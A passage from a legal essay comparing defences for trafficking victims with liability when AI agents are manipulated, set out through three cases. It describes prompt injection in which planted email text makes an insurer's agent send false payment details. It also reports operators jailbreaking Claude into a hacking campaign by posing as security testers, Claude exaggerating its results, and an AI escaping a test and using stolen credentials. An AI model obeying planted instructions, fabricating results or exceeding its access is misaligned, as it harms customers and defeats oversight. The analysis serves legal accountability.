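Under principle 7, little is left to decide once the court accepts that he trafficked her. The adult version of section 45 requires a further finding, but for a purpose offence it largely repeats a question the court has already answered. To prove abuse of vulnerability at the man's trial, the prosecution would have to show that she reasonably believed she had no acceptable alternative to performing. At her own trial, the jury would consider whether she had a realistic alternative. Two juries could hear the same evidence about the same debt and reach opposite conclusions, so she could be convicted even if he were convicted of trafficking her.

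A consequence test avoids that contradiction and is the better rule for purpose offences. The argument for it is weaker for other offences. A woman who could not leave a webcam house may still have had a choice about stealing from a neighbour, so it is useful to ask separately about compulsion in such cases.

### The principle's sources and reasons

The Palermo Protocol contains no rule against punishing victims, although the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights proposed one during the negotiations. The rule entered international law through principle 7, the Council of Europe convention, the EU directive of 2011, a 2014 protocol on forced labour and the ASEAN convention of 2015. Mullally lists sixteen countries that have a version of it in their own laws and argues that non-punishment is now a general principle of law, which would bind even states that have signed none of these treaties.

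The texts support that claim only in part. Under all of them, states should not treat trafficking victims as ordinary offenders. But one refers only to a "possibility", under the ASEAN convention states are only to "consider" it, and the texts differ on whether the victim must have been compelled. Mullally herself acknowledges that states dispute the principle's scope and content. A defendant will usually do better relying on a national statute than on the principle.

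Four reasons for the non-punishment principle recur in this literature. It is unfair to punish someone for an act she had no real choice about. Prosecution also harms her recovery, as the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *V.C.L. and A.N.* A victim who fears prosecution will avoid the police, who then lose a witness. And a state that concentrates on prosecuting victims leaves their controllers free. ASEAN (2025), in a guideline on applying the principle, adds that each arrest of a victim confirms the traffickers' warnings that victims will be arrested.

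The guideline explains the first reason in a way that could hurt defendants. It argues that a trafficked person lacks criminal intent because the trafficker's methods have damaged or diminished it. That fits someone tricked into carrying a sealed package, but not a man who writes a fraud message under guard, knowing that it is false and that a stranger will lose money. If his protection depended on a lack of intent, a prosecutor could defeat it by proving that he understood the message, much as the judges in Garut relied on a finding that the defendant had acted deliberately. Gardner's account of excuses is safer for victims because it accepts that the man intended the act but holds that the law should excuse him because of the pressure he was under.

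Mullally also concludes from these reasons that a lighter sentence is not enough, because it leaves the victim with a conviction. She says the protection should cover fines, immigration detention and closed shelters as well as prison, and that states should not make it depend on whether the victim testifies or the trafficker stands trial. She also argues that it applies to any offence, however serious, that is a direct consequence of the trafficking.

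### The offences that section 45 leaves out

The UK Parliament has rejected that last conclusion. Schedule 4 lists well over a hundred offences to which section 45 does not apply, including murder, kidnapping, robbery, arson and most serious sexual offences.

Several of the exclusions could affect people whose traffickers use cameras. They include exposure, voyeurism and offences of causing or arranging the sexual exploitation of children. The UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) added sending genital images, and sharing intimate images to cause distress or for sexual gratification, but not the basic offence of sharing an intimate image without consent. The list also omits fraud, publishing obscene material, and the main offence of making or distributing indecent photographs of children. A fifteen-year-old whose blackmailer forces her to photograph herself can therefore rely on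 section 45 if prosecutors charge her with making the image.

The list of excluded offences has some odd results. An adult victim accused of making a child watch a sexual act can use section 45, because that offence is not on the list, but a child accused of the same conduct cannot, because the separate offence for defendants under eighteen is on it. A compound worker who talks a stranger into a fake investment commits fraud and can use the defence. If he then threatens another stranger with the release of intimate pictures on the guards' orders, he commits blackmail, which is on the list, so he cannot use it. The guards chose which crime he would commit, and he may have had no more choice about the second message than the first.

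Duress is much harder to establish, but *Howe* and later cases exclude only a handful of offences from it. The compound worker could plead duress to blackmail if the guards had threatened to beat him badly. If they controlled him only through debt, he would have no defence at trial and could only hope that the prosecutor dropped the case. According to the official notes to the *Modern Slavery Act 2015*, prosecutors can still do this for an excluded offence if a trial would not be in the public interest. The defendant cannot put that argument to a jury.

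According to the notes, the exclusions are meant to avoid a loophole for serious criminals. Legislators had some reason to worry. The prosecution has to disprove the defence, so some false claims will succeed, and a mistaken acquittal for rape or murder is worse than one for growing cannabis. The excluded offences also have victims of their own.

A person who was not trafficked, or who had a realistic alternative, already fails section 45 without the list of excluded offences in Schedule 4. The list therefore also catches people who would have met every other condition. The ASEAN guideline quotes a better solution from an earlier UN special rapporteur, who argued that the more serious the offence, the more closely the authorities should examine the circumstances. A court could follow that approach for blackmail and the image offences without treating any defendant leniently. Ministers can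 amend Schedule 4 by regulation, without a new Act, but most changes so far have made the list longer.

Critics also want reforms to section 45 itself. In a doctoral thesis, Simpson compared it with the defences in five US states and concluded that it does not protect victims adequately. Modern Slavery PEC recommends training for police, lawyers and judges, including on the bias that comes from expecting an "ideal victim". Mullally wants states to replace the compulsion test with a causal link test.

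### The EU and ASEAN texts

In 2024 the European Union extended Article 8 of its trafficking directive from victims' involvement in "criminal activities" to "criminal or other unlawful activities", which include administrative offences such as working without a permit. The article applies to acts that victims "have been compelled to commit as a direct consequence" of being trafficked, so it requires both compulsion and direct consequence. For an adult, it is therefore no more generous than section 45.

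Member states had until July 2026 to comply, but the article requires only that authorities be "entitled" not to prosecute or punish. A government whose prosecutors already have discretion to drop cases may conclude that it has nothing to change. France and Finland still had no specific provision when La Strada International compared national laws, more than ten years after the original directive. The organisation had lobbied for a stronger article that would also clear victims' criminal records, and regrets that the EU did not adopt one.

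In South-East Asia, the guideline that ASEAN launched in June 2025 goes further. It applies the principle to all unlawful acts directly related to the trafficking, including cyber-scamming and terrorism, and does so from the moment an official has a credible suspicion that someone is a victim. But the guideline is not binding, and national laws vary widely. According to ASEAN, Indonesia protects only victims who were compelled, while the Philippines also protects those who obeyed a trafficker's order. Cambodia and Singapore have no explicit provision. Laos protects victims only from charges of illegal immigration and prostitution, and Myanmar's provision covers trafficking, immigration, work and document offences.

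A person forced to commit online fraud in Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar, where many of the scam compounds are, therefore has no explicit statutory protection against a fraud charge. In Thailand, prosecutors need the justice minister's written permission to charge a trafficking victim with certain immigration, prostitution, document and work offences. Researchers found in 2022 that no prosecutor had ever asked for it. Prosecutors may be leaving victims alone, or they may be charging victims whom nobody has recognised as victims, and so not think to ask.

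### What happened in 28 European cases

La Strada International collected 28 cases from member organisations and partners in eleven European countries. In its view, the authorities should have applied the principle in all of them. They did so correctly in eight, partly in seven and not at all in eleven, and two were still open.

| Countries | Correctly applied | Partly applied | Not applied | Still open | Total |
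|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a specific provision | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Without one | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

Victims did better in the five countries with a specific provision. The numbers are small, though, and came from organisations that help victims, so they are not a sample of all prosecutions. Some of the successes are also doubtful. La Strada International defines correct application as no punishment at all, but the seven successes include a British man who received a suspended prison sentence and 80 hours of unpaid work for supplying cannabis, and a Romanian woman who spent a month in prison in Romania and nine days in England before a lawyer recognised her as a victim.

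Most of the failures began before anyone had to choose between the compulsion and direct consequence tests. In eight of the cases that the organisation counted as partial or failed, nobody considered the principle at any stage. In a British case from 2023, the prosecutor told the court that men had taken the defendant's passport, threatened to kill him and put him to work in a cannabis house to pay off a £10,000 debt. That account probably met the adult test in section 45 and might even have supported a defence of duress. Nobody raised section 45, and the defendant received thirteen months in prison. Heys found that UK practitioners knew the procedure for the section 45 defence but were less sure of its finer points.

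Police in Spain refused to recognise a woman as a victim because she could not name the people who had sent her there with drugs. They had sent her instructions and threats against her children in anonymous notes. An anti-trafficking organisation wrote a report for the court, but her lawyer never submitted it, and she was sentenced to five years in prison. Another woman, whose lawyer did submit such a report, received the same sentence.

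Authorities sometimes recognised people as trafficking victims but let their penalties stand. A Swiss canton fined a woman several times for selling sex in breach of Covid rules, and her trafficker paid the fines from her earnings. The authorities later accepted that she was a victim but did not cancel the fines, so the state kept money that came from her exploitation.

None of these charges involved a webcam, but the pattern matters for case A. A generous test will help the woman only if the police look for trafficking, her lawyer knows the defence and the court hears the evidence. The choice of test becomes decisive later, when everyone knows about the debt and the dispute is over whether it is enough to excuse her.

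### Which reasons hold for an AI agent

No court can convict the insurer's email agent in case B, so it needs no defence. People may still want to treat it as the culprit by switching it off and declaring the matter closed. We can use the four reasons for protecting trafficking victims to check whether anything is wrong with that.

Fairness to the apparent author barely applies to the email agent. A trafficked woman obeys because she would suffer for refusing, whereas the agent loses nothing by ignoring a planted instruction. It followed the instruction because it failed to distinguish the outsider's text from the insurer's orders, so retraining or replacing it is a repair rather than a punishment.

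That answer would be harder to accept if AI systems could suffer, and people in the industry disagree about whether they can. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status but has taken steps to limit extreme abuse of them. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, and he has called concern for their welfare dangerous. The dispute changes little in case B. If Anthropic's caution is justified, engineers might owe the agent some care in how they test and correct it, but the insurer would still have to stop it from sending false payment details.

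The recovery argument does not carry over to the agent either. Engineers may need to delete the planted text from the agent's stored notes so that the agent does not act on it again, but that is maintenance. In case B, the sixty customers who lost money are the people who need to recover.

Witnesses are still needed when the apparent author is an AI agent. The agent's records matter more than its answers, but the insurer's staff control those records and may fear dismissal or a lawsuit. If a company blames employees for every attack they report, they will learn to delete the strange email and say nothing. Protecting someone who reports promptly and honestly would serve the same purpose as protecting a trafficking victim who comes forward. The company has a weaker claim to protection. Mullally insists that a victim's protection must never depend on her cooperation, whereas a regulator can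 reasonably require an insurer to hand over its logs.

The last reason, aiming punishment at controllers, applies almost unchanged. If the investigation ends with the agent, the outsider keeps the 120,000 euros and can try another company. Like a trafficker, he benefits when investigators look only at the visible author. The important difference is that correcting the agent removes one of the outsider's methods, while imprisoning a coerced performer does not stop her controller, who can replace her. An investigator should therefore pursue the outsider and also have the agent corrected, which the non-punishment principle does not forbid.

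### A link test for case B

The agent needs no excuse, but investigators still need a way to decide how far the outsider's manipulation explains the harm. Section 45 suggests two questions.

The first question, as in the consequence test, is whether the agent would have sent the false payment details without the planted text. Engineers can answer it by running a copy of the agent with and without the outsider's email. If the copy sends false details in 70 of 100 runs with the email and in none of 100 runs without it, the planted text almost certainly caused the harm. If the copy instead sends false details in 15 of the runs without the email, the agent has a fault of its own, and the outsider's email explains only part of the problem.

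The second question, which replaces the reasonable person standard, is whether a well-built agent would have resisted the manipulation. Investigators could test this by giving the same email to ten other agents set up for the same job. If nine ignored it, the insurer's agent was unusually easy to fool. If all ten obeyed it, the attack may have been impossible to prevent at the time, or the whole industry may have been careless. To tell which, investigators would have to find out what protections were available then and what they cost.

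The comparison with section 45 fails when it comes to the agent's own limitations. A jury considers a defendant's age or disability, which she did not choose, and this makes her easier to excuse. But an agent may be easy to fool because the insurer bought a cheap model or switched off a filter. If investigators compared it only with equally weak agents, the companies would benefit from their own choices. The standard should depend on the agent's job. An agent that can write to 4,000 customers about payments needs to be harder to fool than one that sorts newsletters.

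The answers also have different consequences. When the prosecution disproves one part of section 45, the defendant loses the defence and may go to prison. In case B, suppose the planted text caused the emails but a well-built agent would have ignored it. The outsider is still the controller and still committed the fraud, but investigators would also ask whether the insurer or the software company should have supplied a better agent. If even a well-built agent would have obeyed, that criticism no longer applies, but investigators could still ask why the insurer let any agent change payment details for 4,000 people without a human check.

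## Reaching the person behind the act

Even if a court excuses the woman in case A, someone should still answer for the streams. The obvious candidate is the man who runs the webcam house, but he never appeared on camera, and criminal law usually defines a crime as something the offender does himself.

Prosecutors could charge the controller as an accessory, someone who helps or induces another person to commit a crime. But an accessory is normally guilty only if the other person is. A man who lends a gun for a killing is guilty of murder only if somebody commits murder with it. Under that rule, clearing a trafficking victim would also clear her controller. Legal systems have found several ways to avoid this result.

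### Innocent agents in English law

English law treats someone who uses an *innocent agent* to carry out a crime as the offender. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, gives an example in its report *Participating in Crime* (2007). A man asks a courier to deliver a package without mentioning that it contains a bomb. The bomb kills the recipient, as the man intended. The courier has committed no crime, and the man is guilty of murder just as if he had delivered the package himself. The doctrine also covers agents who are legally insane or under ten, the age of criminal responsibility in England.

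The Court of Appeal applied the idea to a more difficult crime in *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975). Leak had persuaded his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. The jury found that Cogan believed she consented, though without good reason, and at the time even an unreasonable belief was a defence to rape. The court quashed Cogan's conviction but upheld Leak's. The case summary *Regina v Cogan and Another* quotes the judges as saying that Leak had used Cogan's body as "the instrument for the necessary physical act".

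Cogan was mistaken about what he was doing, whereas the apparent author in *R v Bourne* (1952) knew but was terrified. Her husband had forced her into a sexual act that was itself a crime, and a court convicted him of aiding and abetting her. According to LawTeacher's *R v Bourne*, he argued on appeal that he could not have abetted a crime when she was not guilty of it and they had no common plan. The appeal court upheld his conviction. It assumed that she could have pleaded duress if charged, and held that this would have excused her without undoing the offence.

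Lawyers call what Leak and Bourne did "procuring" an offence. Under an 1861 statute, anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. A procurer causes the act, which is more than helping with it. Someone who secretly adds alcohol to a driver's soft drink procures the offence of drunk driving, even though the driver doesn't know he is over the limit.

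English law also stops prosecutors from treating a victim as an accessory to the crime against her. In *Tyrrell* (1894), prosecutors accused a girl under sixteen of encouraging a man to have sex with her. The court held that she could not be guilty, because Parliament had created the offence to protect girls like her. By the same reasoning, the woman in case A could not be an accessory to her own trafficking, however willing she seemed. She could still face a charge for the streaming if the law against it exists to protect public morals rather than performers.

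### Objections to treating a person as an instrument

The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom the Law Commission quotes, thought it a "violent wrench of the English language" to say that Leak committed rape when Cogan performed the act. The wording matters because people should be able to tell from an offence's definition whether it covers them. Some offences cover only certain people. Only a married person can commit bigamy, for example, so a bachelor who tricks a married friend into a second wedding does not fit the definition, however much he deserves punishment. Leak did not fit the definition of rape either, because in 1975 a husband could not in law rape a wife he lived with.

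The Law Commission proposed a statute that would make the controller guilty in such cases. According to the Commission's *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime*, the government accepted the proposal but will not implement it, so the judge-made rule remains the law.

The Commission also decided against extending innocent agency to people who act under duress. It reasoned that such a person knows what she is doing, so she is not "a wholly innocent agent", and whoever threatened her should remain an accessory. A trafficked woman might find that wording harsh, but it does not affect her acquittal, and her controller faces the same maximum sentence whether labelled a principal or an accessory.

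The Commission's approach may even make him easier to convict. If the prosecution had to prove that she was a mere instrument, his lawyer would try to show that she made her own decisions, perhaps by pointing out that she argued about her share of the money or refused a customer. A person under someone's control can do both. Under *Bourne*, the prosecution does not have to prove that she was a mere instrument. According to the Commission's summary, the courts have convicted people who brought about an act "by lies, threats or other underhand behaviour", which seems wide enough to include an invented debt.

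### Control over the act in American, German and international law

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, has a similar rule in section 2.06. A person is accountable for someone else's conduct if he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it and has the state of mind the offence requires. The section also deals with the bigamy problem by letting courts, in most cases, convict someone who could not legally commit the offence himself. States have adopted the code to differing degrees. A separate federal statute punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if he or another person had performed it directly.

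German law puts more weight on who controlled events. Under section 25 of the Criminal Code, an offender is anyone who commits the offence himself or "through another". Claus Roxin, the scholar who did most to develop the theory behind this, argued from 1963 that the central figure in a crime is the person with control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). Someone can have that control without being present, by coercing the person who performs the act, exploiting that person's mistake, or commanding an organisation that will carry out his order no matter who receives it.

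In 1988, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which two people had convinced a gullible policeman that a "Cat King" would destroy millions of people unless he killed a certain woman. One of the two hated her out of jealousy. The policeman stabbed her, but she survived. The court held that he was guilty of attempted murder because he could have recognised that the killing was wrong. It held that the two who had deceived him were also guilty of attempted murder, committed through him. A controller can therefore be an offender in his own right even when the apparent author is guilty too.

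Roxin's point about organisations applies to scam compounds. If one worker refuses to write fraud messages, the operators can replace him, so the boss can count on the messages going out. In 1994 the same German court used this reasoning to hold East German leaders responsible for killings by border guards, although the guards were also guilty.

Coercion is harder to fit into the German scheme. Many German lawyers accept that someone controls an act by coercion only if the pressure would excuse the person who performs it. A debt without any danger to life, health or freedom would usually not excuse her, so the man in case A might count only as having incited her to stream, though he would face the same range of penalties as a perpetrator.

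The statute of the International Criminal Court avoids this problem. Under Article 25(3)(a), a person can commit a crime through someone else "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that the rule covers innocent agents, guilty subordinates and whole hierarchies. The court relied on it to convict Dominic Ongwen of attacks that his fighters carried out. The rule applies only to crimes such as genocide and war crimes, but it would be a good model for trafficking cases because a court could convict the controller without first deciding whether his victim had an excuse.

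### An AI system as the innocent agent

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed applying the old doctrine of innocent agency to AI. In his model of "perpetration via another", the AI system is the innocent agent, and the offender is the programmer or user who commits the offence through it. He added two models for other situations. One makes people liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of what they did with the system, and the other makes the system itself liable.

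Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* compares the innocent-agent model with Australian law, under which someone who imports drugs through an unsuspecting airline is the principal offender. The comparison is useful because an airline isn't a human being either, though unlike an AI agent it is a legal person.

Hallevy kept all three models in a later restatement, *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*. Other scholars have mostly accepted holding the human liable but rejected punishing the machine. According to Coco, the dominant view in international law is that an AI system has no mental state that could make it guilty and cannot experience punishment.

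Coco also doubts that the innocent-agent model is necessary, since it covers crimes committed through another person and an AI system is not a person. He argues that people do not use an AI system like an instrument because "it *is* an instrument", so he would convict the human as the direct perpetrator. In one of his examples, a specialist secretly corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it will strike hospitals. Coco compares this to pulling a trigger.

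Coco concedes that the choice makes little difference, since the human is a perpetrator either way. His approach is still safer where a statute refers to another "person", because a defence lawyer could otherwise argue that no such person existed. He writes about international crimes, but the point applies equally to fraud.

In one respect, an AI agent fits the doctrine of innocent agency better than a human being does, because it cannot be guilty and so nobody has to examine its guilt. In *Cogan and Leak*, the jury had to decide what Cogan believed, and in *Bourne* the judges had to assume that the wife had a defence. The doctrine also treats the innocent agent as an instrument, which can demean a person but not an email program.

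In practice, though, the person controlling an AI agent may be much harder to find than a trafficker. A coerced person can often describe the man who threatened her, while the agent in case B has only an email from a stranger. A trafficker also knows whom he is controlling, but someone who hides instructions in a web page may not know which agents will read them.

The Law Commission considered a similar case, in which a man writes to his nine-year-old nephew, promising a present if the boy sets fire to a cricket pavilion. The boy shows the letter to his younger brother, who starts the fire. The Commission would convict the uncle because he intended someone to start the fire and is as much to blame as if the older boy had done it. On that reasoning, a person who plants instructions for any AI agent that reads them should not escape liability merely because he had no particular agent in mind.

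An agent may also go beyond the planted instructions. The Commission would hold a man responsible if he told a child to steal a video recorder and the child brought him a radio instead, but not if the child, annoyed at finding no recorder, burned the house down. Suppose an attacker plants text instructing an agent to forward a customer list, and the agent also deletes the insurer's backups. The attacker intended the theft but perhaps not the deletion. To convict him of the deletion, prosecutors would need an offence that covers recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

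### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that was using its Claude Code agent to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

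The human operators had to deceive Claude, because Anthropic trains it to refuse such work. They said they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was helping to test defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, and decided which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated or invented them.

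Claude did most of the work, but the operators knew that the story was false, chose the victims and decided at each important point whether to go on. On Roxin's account, they controlled the act even though they performed little of it. English law leads to the same conclusion, since it holds a person who sends a bomb by courier guilty of the crime.

The figures and the attribution come from Anthropic's report on the misuse of its own product. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and informed the authorities and affected organisations. Its report names no individual, so a prosecutor who wanted to use Roxin's theory would still need to identify a defendant.

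### The gap in US hacking law

Much of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American hacking statute, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the rule on exceeding access narrowly. A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He had misused the database, but the court held that he had not broken this rule because he had permission to enter it, whatever his motive.

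Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (2026) that the statute therefore doesn't cover prompt injection. The attacker puts text in his own email or web page and never enters anyone's system. The agent enters only where its user has allowed it to go, so nobody enters without permission. Khanna proposes that Congress extend the rule to cases where someone makes an authorised system do something its user did not approve.

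The gap looks narrower if a court treats the agent's access as the attacker's. If the outsider in case B had opened the insurer's customer list himself, he would have done so without authorisation. The federal statute on causing crimes applies to anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if he performed it directly, and it does not expressly require a human being to carry out the act. On this argument, the agent's permission protects the insurer's staff but not an outsider who exploits it. A defendant could answer that *Van Buren* concerns whoever actually used the computer, and that judges should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in his favour. The courts have not yet settled the point.

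Prosecutors could also use a CFAA offence that does not require entering a system. It punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts as any of these, and whether the attacker causes the transmission when the agent makes its own decisions along the way.

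Neither doubt seems serious in case B, because an email is information and the outsider sent it to the insurer's server himself. Causation would be harder to prove if he had put the text on a web page and waited for an agent to fetch it.

The damage requirement is a bigger obstacle. The CFAA defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An agent that deletes backups clearly causes damage. The agent in case B read a list and sent 4,000 emails, and the insurer's computers may have worked normally throughout. The charge would be much stronger if the agent had also changed the payment details in the insurer's records.

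Khanna's essay compares planted instructions to SQL injection, a comparison that favours prosecution. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a box meant for, say, a customer's name, and the database carries them out. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers this unauthorised because it goes against the system's intended function. A planted instruction likewise misuses a channel meant for reading. Ido Kilovaty argues in Lawfare that manipulating an AI system can be a crime under the CFAA, though he accepts that some manipulation is protected speech or legitimate security research.

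Berris (2023) points out in *Cybercrime and the Law* that federal prosecutors have several statutes for computer-related crime. In case B, they would hardly need the CFAA. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money by deception and the use of electronic communications, regardless of whose computer the fraudster entered. The gap that Khanna describes matters more when an attacker wants only to read someone's private mail.

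### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers planted instructions more easily. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform any function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. He need not have a particular computer or data in mind, so the offence can cover text planted for any agent that happens to read it. The agent's permission does not protect him if he had none himself.

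Section 3 punishes unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. Causing an act counts as doing it. A prosecutor could argue that a stranger who gets an agent to follow the stranger's orders instead of its owner's has impaired the operation of a program.

In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a court held that the owner of a computer consents to receiving ordinary email but not to messages meant to disrupt the system. The case concerned a teenager who had sent his former employer some five million emails. The court rejected an argument similar to one an attacker might make, that a company with a public email address invites people to write to it. One email is very different from five million, but the court's reasoning depends on what the sender was trying to do.

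### Charges and rulings up to December 2026

Prosecutors already charge people who use AI as a tool for fraud. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced the indictment of three people accused of stealing about $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers (CBS News, *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), they are charged with wire fraud, identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy, but not hacking. The three have not stood trial. Prosecutors need no special theory about AI, because they say the defendants themselves used it to trick employees into sending money.

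People who plant instructions for AI systems have so far been disciplined rather than imprisoned. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers who had hidden an instruction in a petition telling AI systems to challenge it only superficially. The court's AI system detected the instruction and blocked it. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* calls this the first reported judicial sanction for prompt injection in litigation.

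In August, *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* (Tom's Hardware) described a similar attempt in the United States. A court worker noticed odd spacing in a plaintiff's filings and found hidden instructions for any AI model that might review them. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have won a conviction for a prompt injection.

American courts have also considered people and companies that send AI agents where they may not have permission to go. In March 2026, a federal judge provisionally ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its shopping agent from entering Amazon customers' accounts. The customers could tell the agent to shop for them, but Amazon's terms limited agents to the public parts of its site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the judge thought Amazon likely to succeed under the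 CFAA. In August, a federal appeals court decided, according to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law but its user might. That is close to Coco's view of AI as an instrument.

Sometimes nobody gave the agent a harmful instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later reported that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). By mid-October, no prosecutor had brought charges over OpenAI's agents (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

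The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires proof that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to the current statute for these incidents. The law professor Paul Ohm argued the opposite at a Senate hearing. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, they would read like an indictment containing a confession.

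An employee would have had a state of mind that the agent lacks, and Ohm's substitution leaves this out. The Law Commission describes a father who forgetfully leaves a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table. His seven-year-old son picks it up and accidentally kills the postman. The father did not act through the boy, but he may be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter. A company whose AI agent escapes from a test is in much the same position.

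The comparison becomes less favourable to the company after each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that after several incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. But knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is different from intending it to, so an offence based on recklessness or gross negligence would fit better than one designed for hackers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to operators of AI agents, according to Mills.

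### The offender in each of the three cases

In case A, the offender is the man who runs the webcam house. He committed trafficking himself, so prosecutors don't need to argue that he acted through someone else. If his country also punishes the streaming, he is guilty of it either because he ran the business or because he procured the woman's performances, as in *Bourne*. Prosecutors can convict him without convicting her. Whether she must answer for the offer she sent to her friend depends partly on how far he controlled that message.

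In case B, the outsider is the offender. He meant the customers to lose money and caused the emails that deceived them. Under English law, he could not defend himself by saying that he had dealt only with a machine, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a system that responds without human involvement. No employee of the insurer intended the fraud, so none of them is guilty of it, whatever the insurer may owe its customers.

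Finding the outsider is harder than describing his crime. Investigators would trace the 120,000 euros to a bank account, but the account holder might be another apparent author, such as a scam-compound victim whom the operators made open it. Before charging her, the police would have to ask her what they should have asked the woman in case A.

In case C, the subscriber is the offender, and a court can convict him without any doctrine of innocent agency. He cheated people with the messages, which he knew were false. In England he would have committed an offence even before using them, by possessing material for use in fraud. His story about a course is further evidence against him, since an honest customer would have had no reason to invent it. Since *R v Jogee* (2016), an accessory in English law must intend to assist or encourage the crime. Nobody at the company that hosts the agent intended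 this, so the company is not an accessory, though it could still be liable in a civil case.

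## What deployers, developers and platforms still owe

Nobody at the company that hosts the agent in case C meant to cheat anyone, but the people who lost money could still sue it. Civil law can make a company pay if it was careless, supplied a defective product, or earned money from something it should have recognised as wrong. These grounds don't depend on whether the apparent author is guilty, so even if a court clears the woman in case A, the website that took a share of her earnings could still be liable.

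### Profiting from a trafficking venture

Section 1595 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lets trafficking victims sue their traffickers, and since 2008 it has also let them sue anyone who knowingly profited. To win against a company that profited, a victim has to prove that:

- someone committed a trafficking or forced labour offence against her
- the company knowingly gained something of value, or attempted or conspired to
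- the gain came from taking part in a venture
- the company knew, or should have known, that the venture had broken the trafficking laws

A company cannot escape liability by choosing not to look, because the law covers what it "should have known." A trafficked person has at least ten years to sue, but the suit must wait until any criminal case about the same events ends.

Courts have argued most about what counts as taking part. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a claim by seven Cambodian villagers against Rubicon Resources, an American company that marketed seafood from Thai factories. The villagers said the factories had taken their passports and forced them to work. Walmart had refused fourteen containers of shrimp over concerns about working conditions, and Rubicon's managers had read press reports of forced labour. Rubicon paused its efforts to sell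 to Walmart, then resumed them, but failed to sell the shrimp in the United States during the period in question.

The court held that an attempt to profit is enough, and that a company can take part in a venture without running it. It sent the case back without deciding whether Rubicon Resources was liable. In July Rubicon took the dispute to the Supreme Court.

Hotels have had more success arguing that they only provided an ordinary service. Buchalter's *A.G. v. Northbrook Industries, Inc* (2026) describes a March 2026 ruling in which another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, held that renting out a room isn't participation, even if the hotel knows about the trafficking, unless there is "something more". The court found enough evidence for a trial because staff at one hotel had let minors back into rooms without identification, and managers at another had given a known offender adjacent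 rooms and limited the cleaning. The victims did not have to show that the hotels knew their identities. The court also refused to treat the victims' own involvement in something unlawful as a reason to throw out their negligence claims.

A month later, a federal court in Florida dismissed a claim against the hotel brand Wyndham. According to Lathrop GPM's *Florida federal court dismisses TVPRA claim against hotel franchisor*, the plaintiff had alleged that Wyndham took revenue from a franchised hotel it knew was a centre of trafficking, and the court held that this did not amount to participation.

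The streaming site in case A benefits if it keeps, say, a fifth of what viewers pay. But under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, hosting her account on its usual terms would not be enough to support her claim. It would be stronger if the site had given the man an account manager, or had let him take over her account again after she reported him.

In the United States, she would also have to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from claims over what their users post. Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, but the Ninth Circuit held in a 2022 case against Reddit that the exception applies only if the website's own conduct amounts to the crime. The website can then be sued only if it actually knew about the trafficking, not merely because it should have known. That seems backwards, since the hotel has to be alert to what its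 guests are doing and the website may hold far more evidence.

No similar statute covers companies that profit from the misuse of AI agents. If one did, the host in case C could argue that selling an ordinary subscription is like renting out an ordinary room. That argument would fail if the host had received complaints about the man and moved him to a more expensive plan.

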